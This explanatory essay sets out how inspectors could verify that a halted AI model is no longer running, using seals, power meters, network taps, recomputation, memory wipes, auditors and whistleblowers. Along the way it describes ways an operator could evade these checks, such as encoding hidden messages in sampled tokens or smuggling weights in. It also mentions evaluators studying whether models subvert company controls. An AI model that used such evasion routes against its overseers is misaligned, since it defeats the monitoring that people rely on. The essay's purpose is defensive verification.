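1. The halting party gives the inspectors a register of its chips, with their locations, types and serial numbers. The draft treaty allows 120 days for this.
2. The inspectors count the chips at each site and open a random sample of machines to make sure that the listed chips are inside.
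3. Electricians disconnect the racks from the grid, the generators and the backup batteries while the inspectors watch.
4. The inspectors put seals on the switches, cable ends and rack doors, and point cameras at them.
5. They return at short notice, check the seals and repeat part of the count.

The random sample matters because an operator could move chips out before the count. Suppose it sends 1,000 of its 100,000 chips to a secret site and leaves empty casings in their place. Three hundred random checks would find at least one empty casing about 95 percent of the time. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip also counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Otherwise an operator could report a few thousand working chips as scrap and send them to the secret site.

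Occasional visits, like satellite passes, would miss most short violations, but seals can leave lasting evidence. If an operator cuts a seal to reconnect a rack, inspectors will find the cut seal on their next visit, even if the rack has been switched off again. This only works if the operator can't copy the seal or block the camera's view.

None of this requires new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years, and weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left. Inspectors could watch a data center's gates in the same way, because a lorry can carry many chips.

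Cutting the power also clears the machines' working memory. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) found that an attacker is unlikely to recover anything useful from most ordinary memory modules ten seconds after a shutdown, though one needed about two minutes. The tests didn't cover the faster memory attached to AI chips. Disks keep their data without power, so the halted model's weights are probably still in the building unless the inspectors have the disks removed.

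The procedure covers only registered chips, and the draft treaty lets an owner keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, off the register and outside the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues chose that limit with training in mind. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to complete a training run of the size the treaty bans. The limit looks high for a halt, because 16 chips can hold one working copy of the halted model at the illustrative figure used earlier. A lower limit would be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues think groups of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but that detection may become quite difficult for groups of fewer than 100.

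### Keeping some machines on

If the halt is only partial, which is more likely, inspectors have to check running machines that belong to the suspected party. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* starts from the rule that neither side should trust a digital chip the other side made. Each side brings its own electronics into the building. Signals pass between the two sets of electronics only through parts simple enough for both sides to inspect, such as glass splitters that divide the light in an optical fibre.

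Cankaya's design still requires guarding the building, with continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cables of the inspectors' devices and everyone who enters, as well as sensors to detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors can check random samples of seals and other components. Cankaya published the design as a working draft to invite corrections, and aims to keep its cost below 10 percent, ideally below 1 percent, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

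Cankaya focuses on the most difficult violation to catch, an approved model doing forbidden work. A system that can catch this should also catch a model that isn't on the approved list. That includes a halted model, because halting a model means both sides have taken it off the list.

An operator that keeps running an AI system it claims to have switched off needs electricity, a way to get requests in and answers out, and somewhere to store the weights, all of which inspectors can check.

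### Adding up the power

Inspectors on site can put their own meters on each rack and on every power supply, including generators and batteries. They measure how much power the permitted work uses in a trial run, then compare each day's consumption with what the declared work should have needed. A large excess means the chips did something the operator didn't declare.

The smallest excess that inspectors could detect depends on how accurate the meters are. If the meters' total is off by 2 percent at a site that draws 100 megawatts, 2 megawatts could go undetected. That could power about 2,000 H100-equivalents at roughly a kilowatt each, enough to run 125 copies of the halted model at sixteen chips per copy.

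More meters help if their errors are independent. Suppose the site has 1,000 racks that draw 100 kilowatts each, and each rack's meter is off by about 2 kilowatts, some too high and some too low. Most of the errors cancel out, and the total is off by about 2 × √1,000, or 63 kilowatts. An error that size could hide about 63 chips instead of 2,000. But if every meter reads 2 percent low because of the same calibration fault, the errors add up to 2,000 kilowatts, which could again hide 2,000 chips.

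The same 2 percent error is almost harmless at a site that is supposed to be off. If the remaining lights, pumps and security equipment draw only 1 megawatt, the error could hide about 20 chips, enough to run one copy of the AI system. A meter built for 100 megawatts may be less accurate at such a low reading, so the inspectors should fit smaller meters to the circuits that stay live. This is a strong reason to switch off whole buildings and move the permitted work into as few sites as possible.

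The inspectors may also misjudge how much power the declared work should need. An operator could run the permitted model inefficiently during the trial and efficiently afterwards, then use the power saved to run the halted model. Total power use would still match the inspectors' estimate, so even accurate meters would not expose the violation.

Inspectors might also learn more from the pattern of the current than from its total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured an AI chip's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, and fitted a statistical model only to idling and inference, the permitted work. The model flagged anything unlike that work. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the chip was training,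 even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways.

That result is about telling training from inference. Telling the halted model's inference from a permitted model's is probably much harder, as it is with other power readings. The method looks more promising for chips that should be idle. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recording, the alarm sounded for 99.97 percent of the idle time. An idle chip's readings are evidently very different from a working chip's, so an alarm fitted to idling alone would probably sound if a chip started to work.

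### Recording what goes in and out

To find out which model did the declared work, inspectors need a record of the requests and answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap that would create this record without revealing the contents to the inspectors.

All traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through the tap. The tap first overwrites the parts of each packet that the operator could use to hide a message, such as unused space and arbitrary identification numbers. If a field must be random, both sides contribute to the random number, so neither can choose it. The tap then holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because an operator could also send a message by varying the time between packets.

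Next, the tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and sends only that to the verifier. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator keeps the full records, and the verifier later picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The operator can't substitute a more innocent record, because the new record's hash wouldn't match.

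Cankaya and colleagues designed the tap to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed. It doesn't stop the halted model from running, and they admit that some results could still get out. The largest leak is through the permitted model's answers, because an operator can steer the model's random choice of tokens to encode a hidden message. Even if inspectors re-run the answers with the same random numbers, about 0.1 bits per token could slip through, or 40 megabits a second for 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second.

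In the earlier example, 310 copies of the halted model produced about 10 megabits a second between them, so the hidden channel could carry their entire output four times over. That capacity is a worst case because it assumes 2,000 tokens a second per chip, which is fast for a large model. At the roughly 60 tokens a second per chip assumed for the halted model in that example, the channel would shrink to about 1.25 megabits a second, which is still enough for the output of about 40 copies.

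Other leaks are tiny by comparison. An operator could send data out by interrupting answers at chosen points and blaming faulty hardware, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about a kilobit a day. Sending a 10-kilobyte program that way would take more than two months, though an agent may need to send only a few lines.

The design doesn't limit hidden data coming in, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave for later work. This gap is serious during a halt, because an operator could smuggle in the halted model's weights among customers' images and documents.

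Inspectors can also fit taps between racks or servers in the data center. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says engineers can add them to existing data centers at different levels of the network. If the halted model needs sixteen chips, a running copy would take up two eight-chip servers, which would have to exchange data that a tap between them could record. The tap would miss a model small enough to run on one server.

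Nobody has yet tested the complete device. Its designers ran a simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect that faster hardware can reach that speed, since other companies already process traffic that fast. They also expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

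### Running a sample again

The hashes prove that the operator hasn't changed its records, but not that the records name the right model. The inspectors check which model was used by recomputation. They choose a recorded answer, and the operator brings the request, the settings and the model's weights into a sealed room in the data center. Machines in the room confirm that the weights belong to an approved model, run the request again and compare the new answer with the recorded one. Only the verdict leaves the room, which limits how much the inspecting side learns about the weights and the customers.

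If the halted model wrote a recorded answer under another model's name, rerunning the query on the named model will usually produce a different answer. Inspectors need to check only a random sample of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1 percent of its records, however large the data center is.

Honest answers can differ too, because AI chips don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding errors occasionally change a token. Inspectors have to tolerate these differences, and this tolerance creates most of the hidden channel in the permitted model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that the same hardware, running the same software with the same grouping of requests, can reproduce an answer down to the last bit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has released software that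 does this for a large model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

Inspectors who need to repeat a computation exactly may not trust the operator's chips, and their own may round numbers differently. Cankaya and colleagues see two possible solutions. The inspectors could use the operator's type of chip but control every cable that leads to it, or they could imitate the chip's arithmetic in software on machines they trust.

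Even a good system will produce some false alarms. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a faulty program or a stray cosmic ray. If the two sides treated every error as a violation, their agreement would soon collapse, but excusing every error would give a cheater a ready explanation. Cankaya therefore wants them to measure the normal error rate in advance and to agree on the steps an investigation would follow.

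Recomputation can also support the power accounts. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer suggests that inspectors measure how many chip-hours the sampled requests take and use this to estimate the total for all recorded requests. If the total is 900,000 chip-hours and the chips were available for a million, up to 100,000 chip-hours could have gone to something else. Some of that will be ordinary waiting time. The inspectors could ask the operator to switch off spare chips or fill the time with work the inspectors can check.

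### Overwriting the memory

An operator can only run a model whose weights are in its machines. To show that the weights are gone, the operator can fill the memory with random data that the verifier supplies or specifies, which leaves no room for anything else. This is called a proof of secure erasure. Monfared and colleagues used the same idea to test part of one chip's memory. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo Design, applies it to every part of a machine that stores data, including the disks.

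Sending enough random data for a whole rack, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a fast connection. Amodo instead has the verifier send a short random seed, and the machine calculates the data from it. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.

A cheater might leave a memory location empty and calculate its contents only when the verifier asks. To prevent this, the design makes each value depend on a long chain of earlier ones. Amodo's processor can calculate about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, but a missing value for ordinary memory takes at least 65,536 hashes in its design, so the reply would arrive too late. This assumes the cheater has no faster processor to help. Amodo uses different hash functions for the AI chips and the ordinary processors, so that one can't easily do the other's calculations.

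The machine also has to wipe everything at once. If it wiped one disk and then another, the operator could move the weights back and forth between them. The operator could also move the weights between connected machines, so the inspectors would have to wipe those machines together or disconnect them from each other first.

A wipe is only useful if the storage it misses is small compared with the model. Cisco sells a server with eight H200s, an Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100. The server has up to 3 terabytes of ordinary memory and 30 terabytes of disk space, and the AI chips add about 1.1 terabytes of their own, for a total of roughly 34 terabytes. The halted model takes up 1 terabyte, as in the earlier example.

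| What the wipe covers | Left unchecked per server | Where the halted model could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| All memory except the disks | 30 TB | Thirty complete copies on one server |
| 99 percent of everything | 340 GB | One copy across 3 servers |
| 99.9 percent of everything | 34 GB | One copy across 30 servers |
| Everything except 1 GiB | About 1 GB | One copy across roughly 930 servers |

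If the inspectors ignore the disks, the operator can reload the model as soon as the inspection ends. They could avoid having to wipe the disks by keeping them all outside the racks, in a store that holds only approved models. Amodo Design says it still has to study this kind of layout.

Amodo built a working version on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It wiped more than 1,900 of the machine's 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. Amodo then measured the method on H200s and extrapolated the results to a GB200 tray, one of the units that make up a rack of newer Nvidia chips. Without disks, wiping the tray should take about 43 minutes. Amodo had to correct an earlier version of these results that left out part of the security requirement.

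Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, because its write speed dropped sharply after about the first 12 gigabytes. Amodo extrapolates from this one disk that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours, though writing to several disks in parallel might shorten that.

People discussing these tests online have also claimed that a rack would keep more than 100 terabytes unwiped. That figure seems to include spare capacity that disks hide from the computer, which an operator might reach by rewriting the disks' control software. Amodo expects the memory it can't wipe to total less than 1 GiB. The difference matters for a halt because 100 terabytes would hold a hundred copies of the example model, while 1 GiB would hold about a thousandth of one. Until someone has tested the disks' hidden capacity, removing the disks is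 safer.

### How good do the checks have to be?

Clymer set out three thresholds for a related problem. He wanted to know when inspectors could be confident that machines with permission to do inference weren't secretly helping to train a new model. He thought they would need at least one of the following:

- an account of more than 95 percent of the computation on the inspected machines
- memory wipes every few minutes
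- recomputation so strict that less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing traffic could carry hidden data

Clymer's reasons concern training. In his scenario, a developer already has 5 percent of its chips in secret data centers, so it would gain little by hiding another 5 percent of its work in inspected ones. The wipes have to be frequent because a developer would keep sending new versions of the model to the inspected machines. Clymer imagined a connection of only 100 kilobytes a second for each rack, which is enough for text. At that speed, even a small 3-gigabyte piece of a model would take about eight hours to arrive, and a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before that.

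A halt changes these thresholds. Accounting for 95 percent of the work is not enough, because 5 percent of 100,000 chips could run the 310 copies in the earlier example. But wipes could be much less frequent. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending a one-terabyte model to a rack would take 116 days, so monthly wipes might be enough. The operator could shorten that time by compressing the weights. After a rollback, it might save even more time, since the permitted model may be an older version of the halted one and the operator would only have to send the differences.

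The recomputation threshold of 0.01 percent is strict enough to stop the halted model from serving many users. If 100,000 chips each produce 60 tokens a second, 0.01 percent of their output is about 600 tokens a second, which is less than one copy of the halted model produces. An agent could still send out a short report.

When Clymer first wrote the post, he knew of no demonstrated system that met any of the three thresholds, and he called it an open question whether governments could build one quickly. He later added that, after more thought and conversations, he considered it feasible to develop these measures at short notice and expected prototypes of some within a few months. He singled out recomputation and proof of memory, which checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all the memory in use.

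Amodo's wipes are still too slow for the original threshold of one every few minutes, since a wipe can take 43 minutes. They may already be fast enough for verifying a halt. One 43-minute wipe a month would take up about 0.1 percent of the operator's working time, and even a 24-hour wipe would take up only about 3 percent.

Amodo Design is building a pilot that should provide evidence on recomputation. Its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a rack of H200s with network taps and DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers despite small rounding differences. The article also describes a testbed run by Lucid Computing, an AI verification start-up, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo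 says both projects are under way but reports no results from either, so most estimates of how well these checks would withstand a determined cheater still come from the people who designed them.

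## Who could do the checking?

Someone other than the halting party has to read the meters, count the chips and tell its rival what they found. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that developers' reports about themselves don't replace outside oversight.

| Candidate | What it can see | Whom it answers to | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Accounts, chip-hours, power and traffic | Its owners, customers and home government | It may have a stake in the developer, or be the developer |
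| Chip maker | First buyers, and reports from some chips | Its owners and home government | The government could order it to stay silent |
| Auditor or embedded evaluator | Whatever its contract with the developer covers | Partly the developer | The developer chose it and limits its access |
| National AI agency | Whatever domestic law lets it demand | Its own government | That government may be the halting party |
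| International inspectorate | Whatever a treaty allows | The states that signed | It may have no right to enter undeclared sites |

### Cloud companies

Cloud companies already keep much of the relevant data for billing and fraud detection. Ansari lists the type of chips a customer uses, the chip-hours, the network links between chips, power draw and traffic, and rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. If a developer claims to have stopped everything, the power and traffic records are better evidence than the bill, because a developer that has reserved 10,000 chips may keep paying for 240,000 chip-hours a day after it has stopped using them.

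A cloud company would find it harder to confirm a halt on one named model, because it can usually see that a customer's chips are busy but not what they are running. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Recognising training also doesn't identify which model is involved. The main exception is a model the cloud company resells through its own service, where it should be able to count the requests for each model.

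Each company's records also cover only its own machines, so a developer could move the halted model to another provider or to its own building. Under one proposal Ansari describes, each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours without looking at the customer's data, and raise an alarm when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal limit. But a customer could stay below the limit by splitting its work among providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to customers. They rate this as moderately effective, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

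The other weakness is that some cloud companies have a financial stake in the AI systems they would be checking. Google develops its own models, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A competitor would be unlikely to accept Google's word that it had stopped running one of its own models. It might believe a cloud company that rents chips to both rivals and would lose business if either caught it lying.

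### Chip makers

Nvidia knows who first bought each chip, but often not where the chip went next. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers and others through server builders such as Dell, or through distributors that usually sell to smaller resellers. Under American export law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless Nvidia knew the reseller meant to divert it.

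Avellar and Grunewald propose checking whether a customer still has its chips by choosing some at random and giving the customer short notice to return them, which would be difficult if it had smuggled them abroad. During a halt, this would test whether the customer still had the chips but not whether it had stopped using them, because a chip returned on time could have been running the halted model the day before.

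Chip makers can also collect signed reports from newer chips, though a rival would have to trust the keys used to sign them. The chip makers' home government decides much of what they may do with this information. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make such checks a condition of export. But Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has outdated technology and too little money, and that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 wouldn't fully close the gap. Export controls are also poorly suited to a reciprocal halt, because they give BIS a reason to check American chips abroad but not to tell Beijing how chips in the United States are being used.

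### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see things that cloud records don't show, such as which models the staff are using. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions,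 and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

METR's job at Anthropic is to assess risks, not to certify that a model is off. But if Anthropic stopped a model, METR could probably find out whether staff were still using it, which is more than outsiders could learn about OpenAI's pauses. METR would have more trouble ruling out secret use by a favoured customer, because it can't see customer data.

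Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. A rival would probably want to know how Accenture meets that standard.

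OpenAI's pilot, announced in November, is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the part most relevant to a halt. Six evaluators will work at OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert the company's controls during internal deployment. They will need some evidence of what the models do inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which would reveal little about a halt. If both pilots began when they were announced, Transluce's will end around the new year and Apollo's in March 2027, so neither team would be there for a halt in April.

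Apollo's terms with OpenAI would also make it hard to report that a halt was fake. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If one of them said that a supposedly halted model was still running, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so, but that would give a rival only a hint that the model was still running.

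Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a rival deciding whether to switch off its own systems would have to judge the access assessors have now.

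A company could also end the arrangement. According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a footnote acknowledges that companies could leave METR's earlier assessment silently at any time. An agreement on a halt should require evaluators to announce when they lose access. Otherwise a rival might keep relying on a check that has ended.

### How much assurance can an audit give?

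Evaluators usually test how a model behaves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make the results informative beyond the specific settings tested. This problem matters less for verifying a halt, because checkers can establish whether machines are running a model without having to predict how it would act in a new situation. But the work requires experts in power supplies and network traffic as well as in AI models.

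There may not be enough qualified auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The outside researchers who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. If a halt covered the models behind such agents, auditors would have to work without them.

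*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The levels become progressively more demanding up to AAL-4, which is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. AAL-4 best fits a halt between rivals, because each side has a motive to cheat and could restart a model the day after an auditor left, but Brundage and colleagues say it is not yet feasible. The pilots at OpenAI, with their fixed end dates and approved access, seem much closer to AAL-1.

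### What the accord and the new laws cover

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators of safety problems and sets no reporting deadlines. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord. A company could ask its auditor to confirm a halt, but the promise doesn't require it to.

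No federal law fills the gap. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The federal government would learn more about internal models, but the summaries, like those California already requires, would not confirm a halt. Delo reports that federal legislation on AI reporting and oversight has stalled in Congress.

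California and Illinois have turned to auditors, but neither arrangement covers confirming a halt. California's auditor registry could help a verifier find AI auditors, but being listed gives an auditor no right to enter a data center. Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, so it can't help with an earlier halt. Even after that, an audit covering a long past period would give little evidence of whether a model is running today.

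The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of any of these bodies. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. It can also fine a provider or require it to withdraw a model from the European market. If it ordered a withdrawal, it would have good reason to check that the provider had complied.

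A check by the European Commission under the EU AI Act would confirm only that a service had closed in Europe. The Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, and its preamble leaves out some purely internal uses. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which a rival government might fear most. The Commission must also protect confidential business information, so it couldn't simply pass its findings to Washington or Beijing.

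### When the rivals are companies

Two companies that agree to halt their AI systems together may break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restrict agreements between competitors, and an agreement to withdraw two competing products leaves customers with less choice. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal, because in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

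Checking adds a second risk, because a company that inspects a competitor's data center could learn about its capacity, customers and costs, and regulators worry that competitors will use such information to coordinate. The usual precaution is to have an independent third party collect the data and tell each company only whether the other has complied. This makes the checking safer but doesn't make the underlying agreement legal. The companies could ask the US Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. They could also ask their governments to order the halt, which would probably be legally safer.

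Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before the technology does. They also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing an agreement at home.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out treaty-based inspections at some nuclear sites in China, alongside two Chinese bodies. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. Inspectors with similar rights could confirm that declared data centers were off, but they couldn't look for the halted model anywhere else.

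A new inspectorate would need its own treaty, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted for a coalition led by the United States and China. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) describes enforceable, mutually binding agreements as "probably not possible right now" and recommends that each country improve safety in parallel. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, are more optimistic. They argue that the two governments don't need to wait for futuristic technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That is far more access than METR or Apollo has now, and the proposal would still depend on both governments naming every relevant company and site.

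China would also have to decide who would do the checking on its side. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight government and military bodies with an interest in AI safety, as well as newer technical networks, but finds no evaluator of frontier AI with clear authority. Delo reports that many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. On the American side, the weakness is funding. The main US AI testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

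*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by American and Chinese researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Auditors and inspectors would presumably belong to the first, and the records of cloud companies and data centers to the last. Shih and colleagues don't claim that both governments would accept any of these approaches today. The methods vary in maturity, and finding practical arrangements that both sides accept will take more research, testing and talks with authorities and companies. The paper also discusses how to develop verification tools that both sides can trust. Developing these tools may be easier to agree on than inspections because neither side has to open a working data center first.

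If inspections do follow, a joint team might be the most credible arrangement. Each country's own agency could handle access and protect secrets while the other country's experts watched and chose what to examine. A recent American criminal case shows why a rival would want its own experts present. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' credentials before the visit, and that inspectors check the people they meet against that list and make sure the equipment works. In a data center that is supposed to be off, a non-working replica looks much like an idle server, so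 the team would have to switch on a few machines of its own choosing and then watch someone switch them off again.

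## Could insiders or spies reveal that a halt is false?

Inspectors can only check the buildings they know about. The people who secretly keep a supposedly halted system running know where it is, which model it is and why their managers want it running. A verifier might learn these things from whistleblowers, interviews, spies, intercepted messages or hacked networks.

Scher and Thiergart think states could have human sources in place in less than a year. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence among their six approaches to verification. They think each of these three could help uncover any type of violation, from a false record to a hidden cluster. But they say it is unclear how effective the three would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how well they keep it secret.

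### What people and messages can reveal

A power meter can show that 5,000 chips are busy, but not which model they are running. The engineer who loads the model knows, and an intercepted message might reveal it too. If the message tells staff to rename the model before the inspectors arrive, the verifier also learns that the violation is deliberate, not the result of someone forgetting to switch off a server.

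Human sources may matter most for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say other methods can't rule out with full confidence even a hidden site as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents, and suggest whistleblower programmes to complement them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds financial intelligence, which might reveal AI chip rentals or hiring. Scher is writing about secret research, but a secretly running model also needs chips and at least a few staff.

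A rival's intentions are harder to discover. According to *Watching the Bear*, a CIA retrospective on American analysis of the Soviet Union, virtually all the intelligence effort went to Soviet capabilities, and analysts more often assumed Soviet intentions than stated them. During a halt, a source close to the leadership might know that it plans to restart the system next month, which no photograph of a data center could show.

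Breaking into a developer's network could produce the most specific evidence, because the software that assigns work to chips usually logs what ran where and when. Such a break-in may also be feasible. Harris and Harris (2025) examined security at American AI companies in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They concluded from interviews with researchers that it had improved but remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks", as quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Developers have tightened security since then.

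Stolen logs are awkward evidence, though. A verifier that publishes them reveals how it got in, and the halting party can call them forgeries. If the halting party notices the intruder, it can feed the intruder false logs. An intruder who can read the logs may also be able to copy the halted model, so the halting party would have good reason to treat the break-in as attempted theft.

Scher points out that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed national technical means and forbade interfering with them. But those treaties required such monitoring to respect generally recognised principles of international law, and few governments would accept that those principles allow hacking their companies. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help, which suggests they don't yet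 have everything they need.

### How a whistleblower programme could work

Baker and colleagues outline a programme in which employees could see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the verifier. In a halt, that might be a statement that a named model hasn't run since 1 March. An engineer who ran the model in April would know that the statement was false. If she hadn't seen the statement, she might assume that the agreement allowed an exception.

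Employees would also meet the verifier regularly in person. If everyone goes, nobody attracts suspicion by going, and the verifier can notice when someone stops turning up. To protect trade secrets, the verifier would ask only about topics the two sides had agreed on, such as whether the employee has seen the halted model running. Employees could also report anonymously.

Scher suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model for rewards. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Breaking a halt might not lead to fines, so the parties would probably have to set up a reward fund in advance.

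Protecting whistleblowers is harder to arrange than paying them. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees from their employers, but an employee who reveals a false halt may need protection from the state that runs the police and the courts. Scher proposes asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. Anonymity won't help much if only twenty people know about the violation, since the state can question all twenty. The verifier could reduce the danger by adding the suspicious building to its next round of random inspections, so that the halting party can't tell whether the inspectors came because of a tip or by chance.

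Interviews may also expose people who intend to keep the secret. Inspectors could ask ten technicians separately what they did on a particular night, then compare the answers with each other and with the site's records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the employee's own country might oversee interviews to prevent inspector misconduct, but the halting party would then hear every answer, making it more dangerous for employees to answer honestly.

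Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists haven't shown that the tests are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection could make interviews more useful, but they don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

### What the law protects now

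Today's whistleblower laws are designed for people who report to their own authorities, not to a foreign inspector. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect a technician who switched the servers back on.

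A US Senate bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would give AI employees federal whistleblower protection. Existing federal laws cover some cases. For example, if a company falsely told investors it had stopped a model, an employee might be able to report the claim to the SEC as securities fraud.

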